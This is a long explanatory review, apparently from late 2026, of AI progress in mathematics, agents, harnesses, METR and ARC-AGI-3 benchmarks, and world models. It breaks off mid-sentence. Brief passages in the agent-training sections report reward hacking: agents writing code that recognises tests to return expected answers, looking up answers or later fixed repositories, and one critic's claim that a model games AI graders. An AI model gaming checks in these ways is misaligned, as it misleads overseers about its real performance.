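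OpenAI says that most of the math results it released followed one fixed procedure and used, on average, about as much computation as three hours of ChatGPT Pro. It told Scientific American that nearly every paper came from a single prompt to a single agent. If so, the release would be a poor example of elaborate search. But OpenAI's earlier work on the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow used a large swarm of agents and reportedly cost millions of dollars in compute (The Indian Express' *OpenAI releases 372 groups of math results from unreleased frontier AI model*). OpenAI hasn't published the prompts for the new results. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, advises treating the single-agent claim as unverified until others can run the model (Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*).

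The proof of the Riemann Hypothesis has been checked much more thoroughly. The hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann posed in 1859, states that all nontrivial zeros of the zeta function have real part 1/2, and it is closely connected to the distribution of prime numbers. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof he had developed with Claude, written in 17 million lines of Lean. A day later, the organisation that develops Lean and the one behind Mathlib, its main mathematical library, certified both the statement and the proof. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) quotes the two organisations as having "full confidence" in the proof.

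They confirmed that the theorem matches the definition of the Riemann Hypothesis already in Mathlib, so Alpöge and Claude had not substituted an easier statement. Sutherland found that the main theorems rely only on Lean's three standard axioms (unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026)). Several independent checkers accepted the proof, including two whose own reliability has been formally proved. One took 28 minutes and another about three (HeadTopics' *リーマン予想の証明をClaudeと共同で完成、Leanで検証完了* (2026)), while finding the argument had taken about six weeks. The proof also covers the generalised hypothesis for a wider family, the Dirichlet L-functions.

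The evidence that the theorem is true is therefore very strong, although nobody yet fully understands why it is true. Anthropic researchers used Claude to shorten the code to about 76,000 lines, and Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo finished checking that version on 26 November. His 265-page explanation was still incomplete, according to Techno-Science's *Riemann hypothesis* (2026). The Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million dollars for a solution, but it had not decided whether to award the prize when International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) appeared in December. The institute's rules require publication, a two-year wait and general acceptance by mathematicians.

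Much less is public about how Alpöge and Claude found the proof. Alpöge chose the approach, which builds on a 1969 proof of a similar statement in a simpler setting. That proof uses a calculus technique that doesn't work for whole numbers. He says he replaced it with a chain of transformations, and that Claude worked out how long the chain had to be (Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis*). He admits he hasn't mastered Claude's parts. The published accounts give no figures for compute or failed approaches, so we can't tell how much of the success came from search and how much from a better model.

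In an earlier attempt at the Riemann hypothesis in August, an unreleased Claude model from Anthropic raised the proven share of the zeta function's zeros on the critical line from 41.6% to 67.2%. It used 31 million output tokens, according to *Anthropic Searched the Riemann Hypothesis Using 31M Output Tokens* (2026), equivalent to 3,100 chains of thought of 10,000 tokens each. The technique it used could not have led to a full proof, even with any number of additional tokens.

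### Open problems on a fixed budget

Announced results are hard to learn from because companies rarely report their failures. When OpenAI presented ten new mathematical results in August 2026, it didn't disclose how many other problems the model had failed to solve (Willison, 2026). The October release is more informative because it implies about nine families of results per hundred problems. However, OpenAI chose both the problems and which results to publish, and the three-hour average excludes the failures.

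Adamczewski and Thomas Bloom designed FrontierMath Erdős to measure the success rate properly. Bloom, who runs a website that catalogues the mathematician Paul Erdős's problems, chose 68 that were still open in August 2026. A solution to any of them would merit a paper in a leading journal. Each model got one attempt per problem, with a budget of $300 and 72 hours, no human help and no internet access. It had to submit a proof or disproof in Lean.

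A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra solved 2 of the 68. GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5 solved none. At about $20,000 for a full run, each solution cost roughly $10,000. The researchers then made further attempts with Astra, with larger budgets and varying setups, and raised the total to five:

| Problem | Successful attempts | Cost of each success |
|---|---|---|
| 74 | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
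| 126 | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 1 | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 548 | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | 1 of 3 | $617 |

All the attempts together cost over $220,000, so the extra $200,000 or so produced three more solutions, at about $67,000 each. Even this overstates the benefit of repeated attempts, because Astra had already disproved problem 1 in the original run, but the disproof didn't count because its $405 cost was over the budget. However, some of the extra money went on problems Astra had already solved, so these figures are only a rough guide to the returns from search.

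Astra made 172 attempts at 56 of the other problems, about three each, and solved none. If its average chance of success had been 2% per attempt, the chance of failing all 172 would have been only 3%. Repeated attempts help with problems like 548 and 571, where the chance of success is moderate. They add little for problem 74, which Astra solves every time, or for most of the list, where its chance is close to zero. An earlier test by Epoch AI showed a similar pattern on a smaller scale. GPT-5 Pro solved six very hard problems in each of two runs, but only eight different ones in total (Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*).

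By 29 October, people and AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 Erdős problems, many of them in OpenAI's October release (Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026)). A newer model appears to have achieved more in a few weeks than a tenfold increase in spending on Astra did. The comparison is imperfect because OpenAI hasn't said how much it spent on the problems its model failed to solve. Still, it suggests that search works best on problems slightly too hard for a model to solve normally, and that a better model expands the range of problems it can solve more than additional search does.

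### Training on what search finds

Search would be much more useful if the solutions it found were used to improve the model. Suppose a model solves one kind of problem once in 1,000 attempts, so it needs about 693 attempts for an even chance of at least one success. If training on the successful solutions raises its success rate to 5%, it needs only 14 attempts. The developer runs the expensive search once, and every later user benefits.

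In formal mathematics, AI systems have improved by repeatedly training on proofs they found. PulseAugur's *OpenAI's neural prover masters olympiad math problems with iterative learning* describes an early OpenAI system that did this, and AlphaProof did the same on a far larger scale. When AlphaProof also trained on variants of each test problem, with days of compute instead of minutes, the share of past olympiad problems it solved rose from about a third to more than half.

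Outside formal mathematics, the verifier's errors also enter the training data. With the verifier from the earlier example, 85% of the accepted attempts would be wrong, which encourages reward hacking. Even if they were all correct, the loss of variety seen in the pass@k experiments would be a problem, because a search gains little from a hundred nearly identical attempts.

It is also unclear how much a model can learn from its most impressive discoveries. AlphaProof practised on tens of millions of statements, many of them easy, while a proof of a famous conjecture is a single example. If the proof contains a method that works elsewhere, training on it could help with many other problems. Bloom's first look at Astra's solutions suggests that it will take time to judge whether they contain such a method. Astra's six disproofs of problem 74 appear to use three distinct arguments, but mathematicians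 have only begun to work out which ideas in them are new.

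## Agents that act, observe and revise

In most search methods, the surrounding software decides how many attempts to make and which ones to keep. An agent makes more of these decisions itself. The model chooses an action, a program carries it out, and the model reads the result before choosing again. The result can give the model information that it couldn't have produced through a chain of thought alone, including evidence that it was wrong.

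### One repair, step by step

Suppose an online shop's software has a failing test. A $100 basket with a 10% coupon should cost $90, but the program returns $99.90. A user asks an agent to fix it. The model writes a short plan and then a tool call, which is text in a fixed format that names a tool and its inputs. This call contains a command to run the tests. The harness, the ordinary software around the model, runs the command, adds the output to the model's context (the text it can read at once) and calls the model again.

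The model next reads the file that calculates discounts. The code divides each discount by 100, but coupons arrive as 0.10 instead of 10, so the program takes off only 0.1%. The model deletes the division and reruns the tests. The coupon test passes, but a test for loyalty discounts now fails with a total of −$900, because those discounts arrive as whole numbers. The model restores the division, converts coupon discounts to whole numbers where the program reads them, and records the difference in a notes file. All the tests pass, so the model writes a closing message without a tool call, and the harness ends the loop.

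The first repair was a sensible guess based on one file, and the second test run showed that it was wrong. *From Chatbot to Digital Colleague*, a survey of agents by Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), describes a sequence like this as a trajectory of states, actions and observations. It treats trajectories as the basic training data for agents, as pairs of instructions and responses were for chatbots. The survey says early agents were fragile because one badly formatted tool call or uncorrected error could derail a whole run.

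### Inside the harness

A long task produces more text than the context can hold. A simple harness deletes the oldest text, which is called truncation. The alternative is compaction, where the model summarises the history and continues from the summary. In the shop example, truncation might delete the record of the failed repair, and the agent might try the same repair again. A summary could record the failure in a dozen words. But the model must write the summary before it is clear which details the task will need later.

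External memory reduces this risk. The agent writes notes, code and results to files, and reads back only what it needs. Zhang, Liu and colleagues call this persistent set of files and tools a workspace. They also describe reusable "skills", stored procedures with their own checks and ways to recover from errors. An agent can use both in a later session without changes to the model's weights.

Some harnesses also let the model call itself on parts of a problem. Suppose a log file has 10 million tokens and the context window holds 200,000. A program can split the file into 100 parts and call the model on each to write a 200-token summary of anything suspicious. The main model then reads 20,000 tokens of summaries instead of the full log. It could still miss a fault that is visible only by comparing two distant parts of the file, unless it requests that comparison.

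A sub-agent is similar, but it runs its own loop with its own context and tools. The main agent might send one sub-agent to search the documentation and another to reproduce a bug. Each returns a short report, so its failed attempts don't fill the main agent's context. But a sub-agent has only the information in its instructions and what it finds with its tools, and the main agent may not be able to spot a mistake in a confidently worded report.

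### Why recovery matters as much as accuracy

Suppose an agent must complete 100 steps correctly and gets each one right 99% of the time. If it can't repair mistakes, it completes the task only about 37% of the time. If it finds and repairs nine errors in ten, the chance that any given step ruins the task falls from 1% to 0.1%, and the agent completes the task about 90% of the time (0.999^100).

For q as the success rate per step and r as the share of errors the agent repairs, the general formula is

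P(success over n steps) = (1 − (1 − q)(1 − r))^n.

The rate of unrepaired errors is the error rate multiplied by the share of errors left unrepaired, so repairing nine errors in ten helps as much as making a tenth as many. Repairing them may also be much easier. With an average of one error per 100 steps, a repair that takes ten extra steps makes a 100-step task only about 10% longer.

The formula assumes that the agent can undo its mistakes, but some actions, such as sending an email, are irreversible. If half of the 100 steps are irreversible, the success rate falls from 90% to 0.99^50 × 0.999^50, or about 58%. Agents also miss errors. In the shop example, the tests revealed the bad repair, but they would have missed an error in a discount that no test covered. An agent that misunderstood the request may repeat the misunderstanding when it checks its work, just as a verifier can miss the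 same error on every reading. Mistakes may also make later ones more likely, since models in experiments by Sinha and colleagues made more mistakes once their earlier ones were in the text.

### Training over whole episodes

Developers can train recovery directly by rewarding the outcome of a whole run, called an episode. For the shop example, the software might start eight copies of the program and run the agent on each until the agent stops. An episode gets a reward of 1 if all the tests pass and 0 otherwise. The algorithm compares the rewards within the group, as in GRPO, and makes the tokens in successful episodes more probable. It skips tool output because the model didn't generate it.

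As with chains of thought, this also reinforces the bad steps in a successful run, such as the deleted division in the shop example. Averaging out their effect takes many episodes. If an action raises the chance of success from 50% to 51%, the difference reaches twice its standard error only after about 20,000 episodes with the action and 20,000 without it.

A more precise method gives each action credit for how much it changes the chance of success:

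credit = V(state after the action) − V(state before it),

where V is the probability that the agent eventually succeeds from that state. The developer can estimate V by saving a copy of the environment and running the agent from it several times. If 4 of 10 runs succeed from just before an edit and 7 of 10 from just after, the edit earns about 0.3. But that took 20 extra runs for a rough judgement of one action, and a developer can't save a copy of a live website. A trained value model is cheaper to use, though DeepSeek found a good one hard to train even for ordinary reasoning.

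Developers can also reward intermediate results, such as each test that begins to pass. This gives the agent feedback sooner but also more ways to cheat. For instance, it might write code that recognises the tests and returns the expected answers.

### Directing other agents

An agent that can start sub-agents has to learn when to divide a task, what to tell each sub-agent and which reports to trust. Suppose four parts of a task take 20, 25, 25 and 30 actions, and the main agent needs another 10 to plan and combine the results. One agent would take 110 actions in sequence. Four sub-agents working in parallel would cut the wait to 40 actions, 30 for the longest part plus the main agent's 10, but the total would still be 110.

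Training all these agents together makes it harder to assign credit, because a sub-agent can do its part well and still be penalized when the overall task fails. Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.5, released in January 2026, includes a feature the company calls an agent swarm. Moonshot trained only the main agent and kept the sub-agents fixed. Early in training, it also rewarded the main agent for working in parallel, because the agent otherwise tended to do everything itself. Moonshot says the swarm finishes some tasks up to 4.5 times faster than a single agent. This is the developer's best-case figure, and it doesn't show that the system can solve harder problems.

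The Countdown experiment by Pan and colleagues also provides some evidence of a gain in accuracy, though its puzzles are unusually easy to divide into parts. In his newsletter Import AI, Clark quotes a bolder claim from the start-up Noeri, that a small model directing other models and tools can outperform frontier models at a fraction of the cost. Noeri is describing its own work, and whether the claim holds must depend on which models the small one directs.

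### From reasoning to acting

Lin Junyang, who led the development of Alibaba's Qwen models until early 2026, expects training of this kind to replace much of today's reasoning training. TMTPost's *离职阿里后,林俊旸首次复盘千问得失* reproduces his March 2026 essay, in which he argues for a move from "reasoning thinking" to "agentic thinking". Reasoning models deliberate and then answer, whereas agentic thinking is, in his words, "thinking in order to act", and is judged by whether the model keeps making progress as the environment responds.

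Lin argues that very long chains of thought often make up for a lack of interaction. A model that can run code doesn't need to write pages of speculation about what the code would do, but it must decide when to stop thinking and act, and how to change its plan when an action fails. Lin therefore expects companies to gain their advantage more from good training environments and harnesses than from reinforcement learning algorithms.

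He acknowledges several difficulties. During training, expensive processors sit idle while the agent waits for code to run, so the system that generates episodes has to run separately from the one that updates the model. Tools also make reward hacking more dangerous. An agent with a search engine may look up the answer, and a coding agent may find a later version of the repository that already contains the fix. Training then teaches the agent to cheat, and the cheating makes its scores look superhuman.

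Lin supports his argument with experience rather than experiments. It fits well with the move in formal mathematics towards models that write Lean with feedback from the checker. But reasoning can also improve in ways other than interaction. OpenAI's Pachocki links the start of the company's major mathematical results to better pretraining. A model may also need to reach a certain level of ability before it can use feedback from its tools.

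### METR's time horizons

The best-known evidence that agents are improving is METR's time horizon. The curve behind it is logistic, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. If t is the human working time and h the 50% horizon, the curve is

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β),

where β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. At β = 1, an agent with a 50% horizon of 16 hours has an 80% horizon of 4 hours.

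In May 2026 METR put the 50% horizon of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more and warned that its tasks couldn't measure longer horizons reliably. METR (2026) notes that the tasks behind the original calculation mostly took people eight hours or less. If an agent succeeds at nearly all of them, its success rate never falls to 50% in the data, so the horizon depends on how far the fitted curve is extended. Even for weaker models, there were few tasks of some lengths. *How to game the METR plot* points out that Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score of zero on tasks of two to four hours was based on just six tasks, most of them from security contests.

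With so few long tasks, small changes in method have large effects on the estimates. In March, METR (2026) corrected an error in its curve fitting, which lowered recent models' estimated horizons by up to 20% and changed those of earlier models less. When METR (2026) revised its task collection in January, its estimate of the doubling time since 2024 fell from 109 days to 89.

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), published by METR on 20 November 2026, updates METR's measurements with much longer and more open-ended tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the time horizon is doubling about every 3.6 months, or roughly tenfold a year. The longer tasks reduce the old ceiling problem, but some of their human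 completion times are estimates, so measurements of the newest models are less certain.

In an outside analysis, *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) allowed for uncertainty in the human completion times, which METR treats as exact. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but a systematic error as large as the differences between people would multiply or divide the horizons by 2.3, so a 40-hour horizon could really be 17 hours or 92. Stronger people may also have worked on the harder tasks, which could change the doubling time as well, but this has not been tested.

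A tenfold increase in the time horizon doesn't always represent the same amount of progress either. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Among tasks that take humans about 2 to 30 minutes, the longer ones were hardly more difficult for AI, so going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Rapid growth in this lower range made agents' progress look greater than it was, but it doesn't account for their later gains on longer tasks.

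### ARC-AGI-3 on two harnesses

Unlike METR's tasks, the simple turn-based games in ARC-AGI-3, from the ARC Prize Foundation, come without instructions. The agent has to explore, work out the rules and the goal, and then plan its moves. People can solve all the games, but the score also depends on how many actions the agent takes compared with people. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester would score 48% on the public games.

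ARC Prize ran Astra in two harnesses. Its Standard harness is the same for every company's models and lets a model carry forward only the notes it chooses to write. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between actions and uses compaction. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives these scores and total costs on the semi-private games:

| Reasoning effort | Standard score | Adapter score | Standard cost (rounded) | Adapter cost (rounded) |
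|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,100 | $17,300 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,300 | $18,100 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,700 | $18,800 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,100 | $19,300 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,200 | $21,300 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $49,800 | $23,500 |

TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* notes that Astra with reasoning turned off in the adapter (bottom row) beats Astra at maximum effort in the Standard harness by 34 points. With reasoning off, there should be little hidden reasoning to preserve, so much of the benefit may come from keeping a better record of the game. The adapter was also cheaper at every setting.

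OpenAI had found a similar effect in July with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that the official harness at the time discarded the model's private reasoning after every action and deleted the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and used compaction, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it used about one-sixth as many output tokens. OpenAI tested its own model, but ARC Prize's results for Astra make the finding easier to believe.

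Many people compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, but the two scores came from different harnesses, so the gap reflects both the model and the harness. In the Standard harness, Astra scored 55 points more than Sol, and the adapter added another 37 points to Astra's score. Changing the harness first gave Sol 25 more points on the public games, which leaves about 62 for the change of model. The game sets differ and scores can't go above 100%, so the exact shares mean little, but the model accounts for the larger share either way.

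Strands Agents, which makes an open-source harness, says the harness raised Claude Opus 5's score from 30.16% to 99.95% with no change of model. That result would favour the harness, but the company was testing its own product, so the test needs to be repeated independently. Extra components can also lower scores. ARC Prize (2026) describes a prize-winning entry that scored best with all its additional components turned off.

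The split between model and harness is partly artificial. OpenAI trains its models with access to their past reasoning, so the Standard harness removes information they learned to rely on. Another model might gain less from having it restored. ARC Prize still thinks a future general AI should solve the games under the standard conditions, where the model has to decide for itself what to remember. The shared harness is the better test for comparing models, but someone who wants a task done should care more about the best combination of model and harness.

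Outside this benchmark, companies rarely publish enough to separate the model's contribution from the harness's. OpenAI reports that Astra and a new version of its Codex harness together completed tasks on a web-browsing benchmark 1.9 times as fast as the previous system, but it does not say how much each contributed.

Astra performed impressively on the games by either measure. In the adapter, it used fewer actions than the median successful person on 96% of the levels. However, the games have fixed rules and a definite end, and ARC Prize itself says they don't represent the open-endedness of the real world.

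### Agents on real work

Companies have begun to publish how well agents do on tasks set by their own staff. OpenAI's first figures covered January to July 2026, and the writer Ramez Naam took them to show that the length of real research tasks agents could complete had stayed flat. According to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), the company's November update showed that agents completed 46% of tasks of two to four hours on their own, up from 23% in March. Their success rate on tasks of four to eight hours rose from 13% to 35%. OpenAI cautions that its staff may have changed which tasks they delegate as the models improved, so better agents may not account for the whole rise.

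In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam sees a large gap between AI performance on benchmarks and at work. He puts the 80% horizon at about 9 minutes inside Google and 16 minutes inside OpenAI, after raising OpenAI's figure to allow for ambiguous requests and faulty tools. Estimates that extend METR's chart using Epoch AI's capability index are 41 times as long for Google and 33 times as long for OpenAI. He also finds that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than those estimates implied.

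Part of the gap arises because the two sources base task length on different people's working times. METR's times are for generally skilled programmers, and Naam notes that a specialist may be up to ten times faster. A 40-hour task on METR's scale could then take a specialist about 4 hours, close to the length at which OpenAI's agents succeed about half the time. The two estimates may therefore be roughly consistent at 50% success. At 80% success, they differ 33-fold, which is too much for a tenfold difference in speed to explain.

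The most likely reason is that length predicts difficulty less well for real tasks. OpenAI's agents succeeded at 79% of requests to monitor training runs but only 25% of requests to write code for running models. An agent that fails at some kinds of short task can't reach 80% reliability even if it handles many long ones. The 50% horizon can therefore rise quickly while the 80% horizon hardly moves, and the 80% horizon matters more to someone who wants to leave an agent unsupervised.

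Results on METR's new open-ended tasks suggest that judgement is one of the models' weak points. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of the evaluations useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* describes less formal trials, in which AI managers in a real café and shop had to deal with staff, suppliers and government paperwork, and finds that models still struggle with complex real-world tasks.

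A more intelligent agent may still misunderstand what the user wants. In *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, Mowshowitz (TheZvi) finds that GPT-6.2 Astra solves extremely hard problems but often fails to work out what the user wanted. He also thinks it is very good at producing what an AI grader would rate highly. This is one critic's view of one model, but training over episodes would be expected to produce this failure if the reward comes from a grader that misses part of the request. An agent can recover from a failed test because it can see the failure, but it gets no such signal when it completes the wrong task.

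## World models and internal simulation

The agents described so far find out what an action does by taking it. That is slow if the action is running a week-long experiment, and risky if it is sending an email that can't be unsent. A world model is a learned predictor that lets an agent estimate an action's result before taking it.

The usual formal setting is a Markov decision process, which Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Agent Learning via Experience Synthesis*, apply to language agents. The environment is in a state s, the agent takes an action a, and the environment moves to a new state s′ and returns a reward r. A world model estimates

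p(s′, r | s, a),

the probability of each next state and reward, given the present state and the action. For a shopping agent, s might be a product page, a a click on "Buy", and s′ the checkout page. The reward might be 0 until the order goes through and 1 when it does. Some world models predict only s′, and the developer supplies the reward separately.

### Planning by imagined rollouts

To plan, the software feeds the current state and several possible action sequences into the model. The model predicts the state after the first action of a sequence, uses that prediction as the starting point for the next action, and continues to the end. Each sequence then gets the score

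r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …,

where γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. The agent carries out only the first action of the best sequence, observes what really happens, and plans again from there.

Suppose a warehouse robot must turn left or right at one junction and then again at the next, with γ = 1:

| Sequence | Predicted reward | Actual reward |
|---|---|---|
| Left, left | 2 + 1 = 3 | 3 |
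| Left, right | 2 + 3 = 5 | 5 |
| Right, left | 0 + 8 = 8 | 0 |
| Right, right | 0 + 4 = 4 | 4 |

The model predicts that the door on the right-left route is open, but it is locked. This error about the second step makes the robot turn right first, when an accurate model would have sent it left. At the next junction the robot sees the locked door, plans again and turns right, for a total of 4. Replanning saves it from ending with 0, but it can no longer get the 5.

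Planners choose the action sequence with the highest predicted score, so they are more likely to pick one that the world model scores too high than one it scores too low. Planning further ahead makes this worse, because each prediction builds on earlier ones and the number of possible sequences grows exponentially. With two possible actions at each step, there are about a million sequences over 20 steps.

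Researchers use internal simulation in at least four ways. An agent can practise inside a learned copy of its environment, or explore a world that a video model generates. A model can predict an abstract summary of the future instead of an image. A language model can predict in text what a command or program will do.

### Practising in imagination

*Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap, 2025) describes how Google DeepMind's Dreamer 4 learned to play the video game Minecraft without interacting with the game during training. The training data was 2,541 hours of recordings of people playing, including every mouse and keyboard action. The model first learned to predict the next frames from earlier frames and the player's actions. It then learned to imitate the players on particular tasks and to predict when a task was complete, which gave it a starting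 policy and a reward. Finally, reinforcement learning improved that policy on sequences that the world model generated.

The test required Dreamer 4 to find a diamond in Minecraft within an hour. An experienced player needs about 20 minutes and 24,000 actions to do this. Dreamer 4 found a diamond in 0.7% of 1,000 episodes and crafted an iron pickaxe, a necessary step, in 29%. An agent built on Google's Gemma 3, a model pretrained on text and images, learned to imitate the same recordings of players and made the pickaxe in 11% of episodes. A version of Dreamer 4 that only imitated players also did better than the Gemma agent, so learning to predict video was useful in itself. Practice inside the world model's simulation improved the results further, most of all on the harder items.

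This result is good evidence for learning control from recordings, but weaker for long-range planning. During the test, a fixed series of prompts gave the agent each intermediate task. The world model's memory covers 9.6 seconds, while an episode lasts an hour. A person playing inside the model could complete 14 of 16 tasks, compared with 5 in the best earlier Minecraft model, but inventory items sometimes changed for no reason. *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023) reports that an earlier Dreamer found diamonds in every training run by practising in the game itself for 100 million steps.

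When Dreamer 4 was trained with actions recorded for only 100 of its 2,541 hours of video, it achieved 85% of the benefit of having all the actions on one measure of prediction quality and the full benefit on another. This matters because most internet video has no record of the actions taken.

### Generated worlds

Genie 3, also from Google DeepMind, generates a world from a text prompt and lets a user move through it in real time. *Genie 3* (Parker-Holder and Fruchter, 2025) reports 24 frames a second, a few minutes of consistent interaction, and a visual memory of about one minute. The model predicts what the user will see, but it does not predict a reward and has no information about the user's goal.

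DeepMind put its game-playing agent SIMA into worlds generated by Genie 3 and gave it goals. The company's announcement reports no success rates and no comparison with training elsewhere, so it shows that agents can act in these worlds but not that doing so makes them more capable. It also lists a narrow range of actions and poor simulation of several agents at once as limitations. In NYU Tandon's *Google DeepMind is using Gemini to train agents inside Goat Simulator 3*, Julian Togelius, a games researcher at New York University, says that "the real world is both harder and easier than video games." He was open-minded about whether the skills of a later version, SIMA 2, would be useful for robots.

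### Prediction without pixels

A model that generates video has to predict every leaf on a tree, although the leaves rarely matter to a robot and nobody could predict them anyway. LeCun's alternative is JEPA, the joint embedding predictive architecture. An encoder E turns the visible part of a video, x, into a set of vectors, and a predictor P uses them to predict the vectors for the hidden part, y. Leaving out the marker that tells P which part is missing, training reduces

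‖P(E(x)) − E′(y)‖₁,

the sum of the absolute differences between the predicted and actual vectors. The model can leave unpredictable details out of its vectors. It could also cheat by giving every video the same vectors, which would make prediction perfect and useless. To prevent this, E′ is a slowly updated copy of the encoder that the training step does not adjust directly.

In *V-JEPA 2*, Assran, Bardes and colleagues (2025) trained such a model at Meta on more than a million hours of internet video. They then froze the encoder and trained a new predictor on less than 62 hours of video of a robot arm and data on the arm's movements. To plan, the software encodes a photograph of the goal, samples 800 possible movements and predicts the vectors each would produce. Over ten rounds, it concentrates its samples around the movements whose predicted vectors are closest to those of the goal. The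 robot makes the chosen movement, takes another image and repeats the process.

The comparison was with Octo, a model that imitates human-controlled robots and had been pretrained on over a million demonstrations. Each model had ten trials per task in each of two unfamiliar laboratories:

| Task | Octo | V-JEPA 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Reach a position | 100% | 100% |
| Grasp a cup | 15% | 65% |
| Grasp a box | 0% | 25% |
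| Pick up a cup and place it | 15% | 80% |
| Pick up a box and place it | 10% | 65% |

Assran and colleagues also planned with Cosmos, a video-generation model. It took four minutes per movement, compared with 16 seconds for V-JEPA 2, and never completed a pick-and-place task. They ran few trials, but the result supports LeCun's view that predicting pixels wastes effort when the aim is to control something.

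The experiments provide less evidence about planning over many steps. In the comparison with Cosmos, both systems planned one movement ahead, and the researchers supplied two photographs of intermediate stages for every pick-and-place task. They list longer planning as an unsolved problem, because errors build up and the search grows. They also had to try several camera positions before finding one that worked.

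*LeWAM* (Balestriero, 2026), a newer JEPA, trains the encoder, the predictor and a generator of promising actions together. Its success rate in visual planning was 89.7% on tasks with a lot of physical contact, up from 28.6% for earlier JEPAs, and 46.2% on long tasks, up from 10.9%.

According to Tech Times' *Yann LeCun's World Model Earns a Formal Proof* (2026), Klindt, LeCun and Balestriero proved that one version of JEPA recovers the true hidden variables of its environment, such as an object's position and speed, up to a rotation. The proof assumes that those variables follow a Gaussian distribution and that the data cover the possible states evenly. In a simulated robot arm, the model recovered the joint angles closely (R² of about 0.95) when the data came from even exploration, but R² never exceeded 0.5 when the data came from an agent pursuing a goal.

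That is awkward for anyone training a world model on recordings of competent agents, because these agents rarely visit the states they should avoid. A second paper from LeCun's group found that current world models are brittle. NYU Center for Data Science's *The CDS Monthly Research Feature* (2026) describes one response, a method that corrects the model while it is planning.

### Language models that predict consequences

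For a language agent, the next state is usually text, such as the output of a command. If a program sets x to 3 and doubles it twice, for example, a language model can learn to predict the values 6 and 12 without running the program. In *CWM*, Meta's FAIR CodeGen Team (2025) trained a 32-billion-parameter model on records of Python programs running and of agents working in software environments. The team describes its evidence that this training helps with programming as "first steps".

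A language model can also write a program that serves as the world model. The survey *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) explains that this avoids a slow call to the language model at every step. The developer can also test the program against recorded interactions and have the language model fix any errors in it.

In *Qwen-AgentWorld*, Alibaba's Qwen Team (2026) trained models on more than 10 million recorded interactions to predict what an environment would return. The paper's test of such predictions is the largest published and covers seven kinds of environment, including terminals, search engines and phones. A judge compared the predictions with the real output and scored the team's larger model 58.7 out of 100, just ahead of OpenAI's GPT-5.4 at 58.3. No model scored above 38 on search results, which depend on a changing web, and factual accuracy was the weakest of the five qualities the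 judge rated.

Learning to predict also seemed to make a model a better agent. The Qwen Team used reinforcement learning to train a 35-billion-parameter model to predict single responses, with no tool use, and then tested it on tasks that require many tool calls. Its score rose from 33.3% to 39.6% on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a test of command-line work, and from 42.2% to 47.4% on SWE-Bench Pro, a programming test. It also improved on three benchmarks in areas the prediction training had not covered. However, the baseline was the same model before this training, not one given as much reinforcement learning of another kind, so some of the gain may come from extra practice at reasoning in general.

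After training, the model's written predictions of what a command would return were right 78.3% of the time, up from 69.9%. If these predictions were independent, a chain of five would be entirely right 29% of the time, up from 17%. The predictions are useful for checking the next command but unreliable for planning a long task without observing the results.

The Qwen Team also cites Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), who trained an agent to predict tool output, which ordinary agent training skips. This roughly doubled the agent's score on Terminal-Bench 2.0.

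Simply giving an agent a world model to consult works less well. *Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight* (2026) found that agents hesitated, over-analysed and misread the simulations. An agent has to learn when to request a forecast and how far to trust it.

### Training in simulated environments

A world model can also replace the environment during training. This avoids running thousands of virtual machines, and an agent can delete a simulated database without harming anyone. But the agent might learn habits that work only in the simulation, so its performance should be judged on real tools.

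DreamGym, built by Chen, Zhao and colleagues at Meta, trains an agent in a simulated environment where a language model predicts both the next state and the reward. It looks up similar recorded interactions to keep its predictions realistic, and invents harder tasks as the agent improves. The researchers report that training entirely in simulation matched standard reinforcement learning in the real environments. Starting in simulation and finishing in the real environment gave results over 40% better than real training from scratch, with less than a tenth of the real interactions. They argue that a training environment needs to be varied and causally consistent, but not perfectly realistic.

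The Qwen Team's results make that claim more precise. They trained a 35-billion-parameter agent in simulated tool environments and tested it on two benchmarks with real tools:

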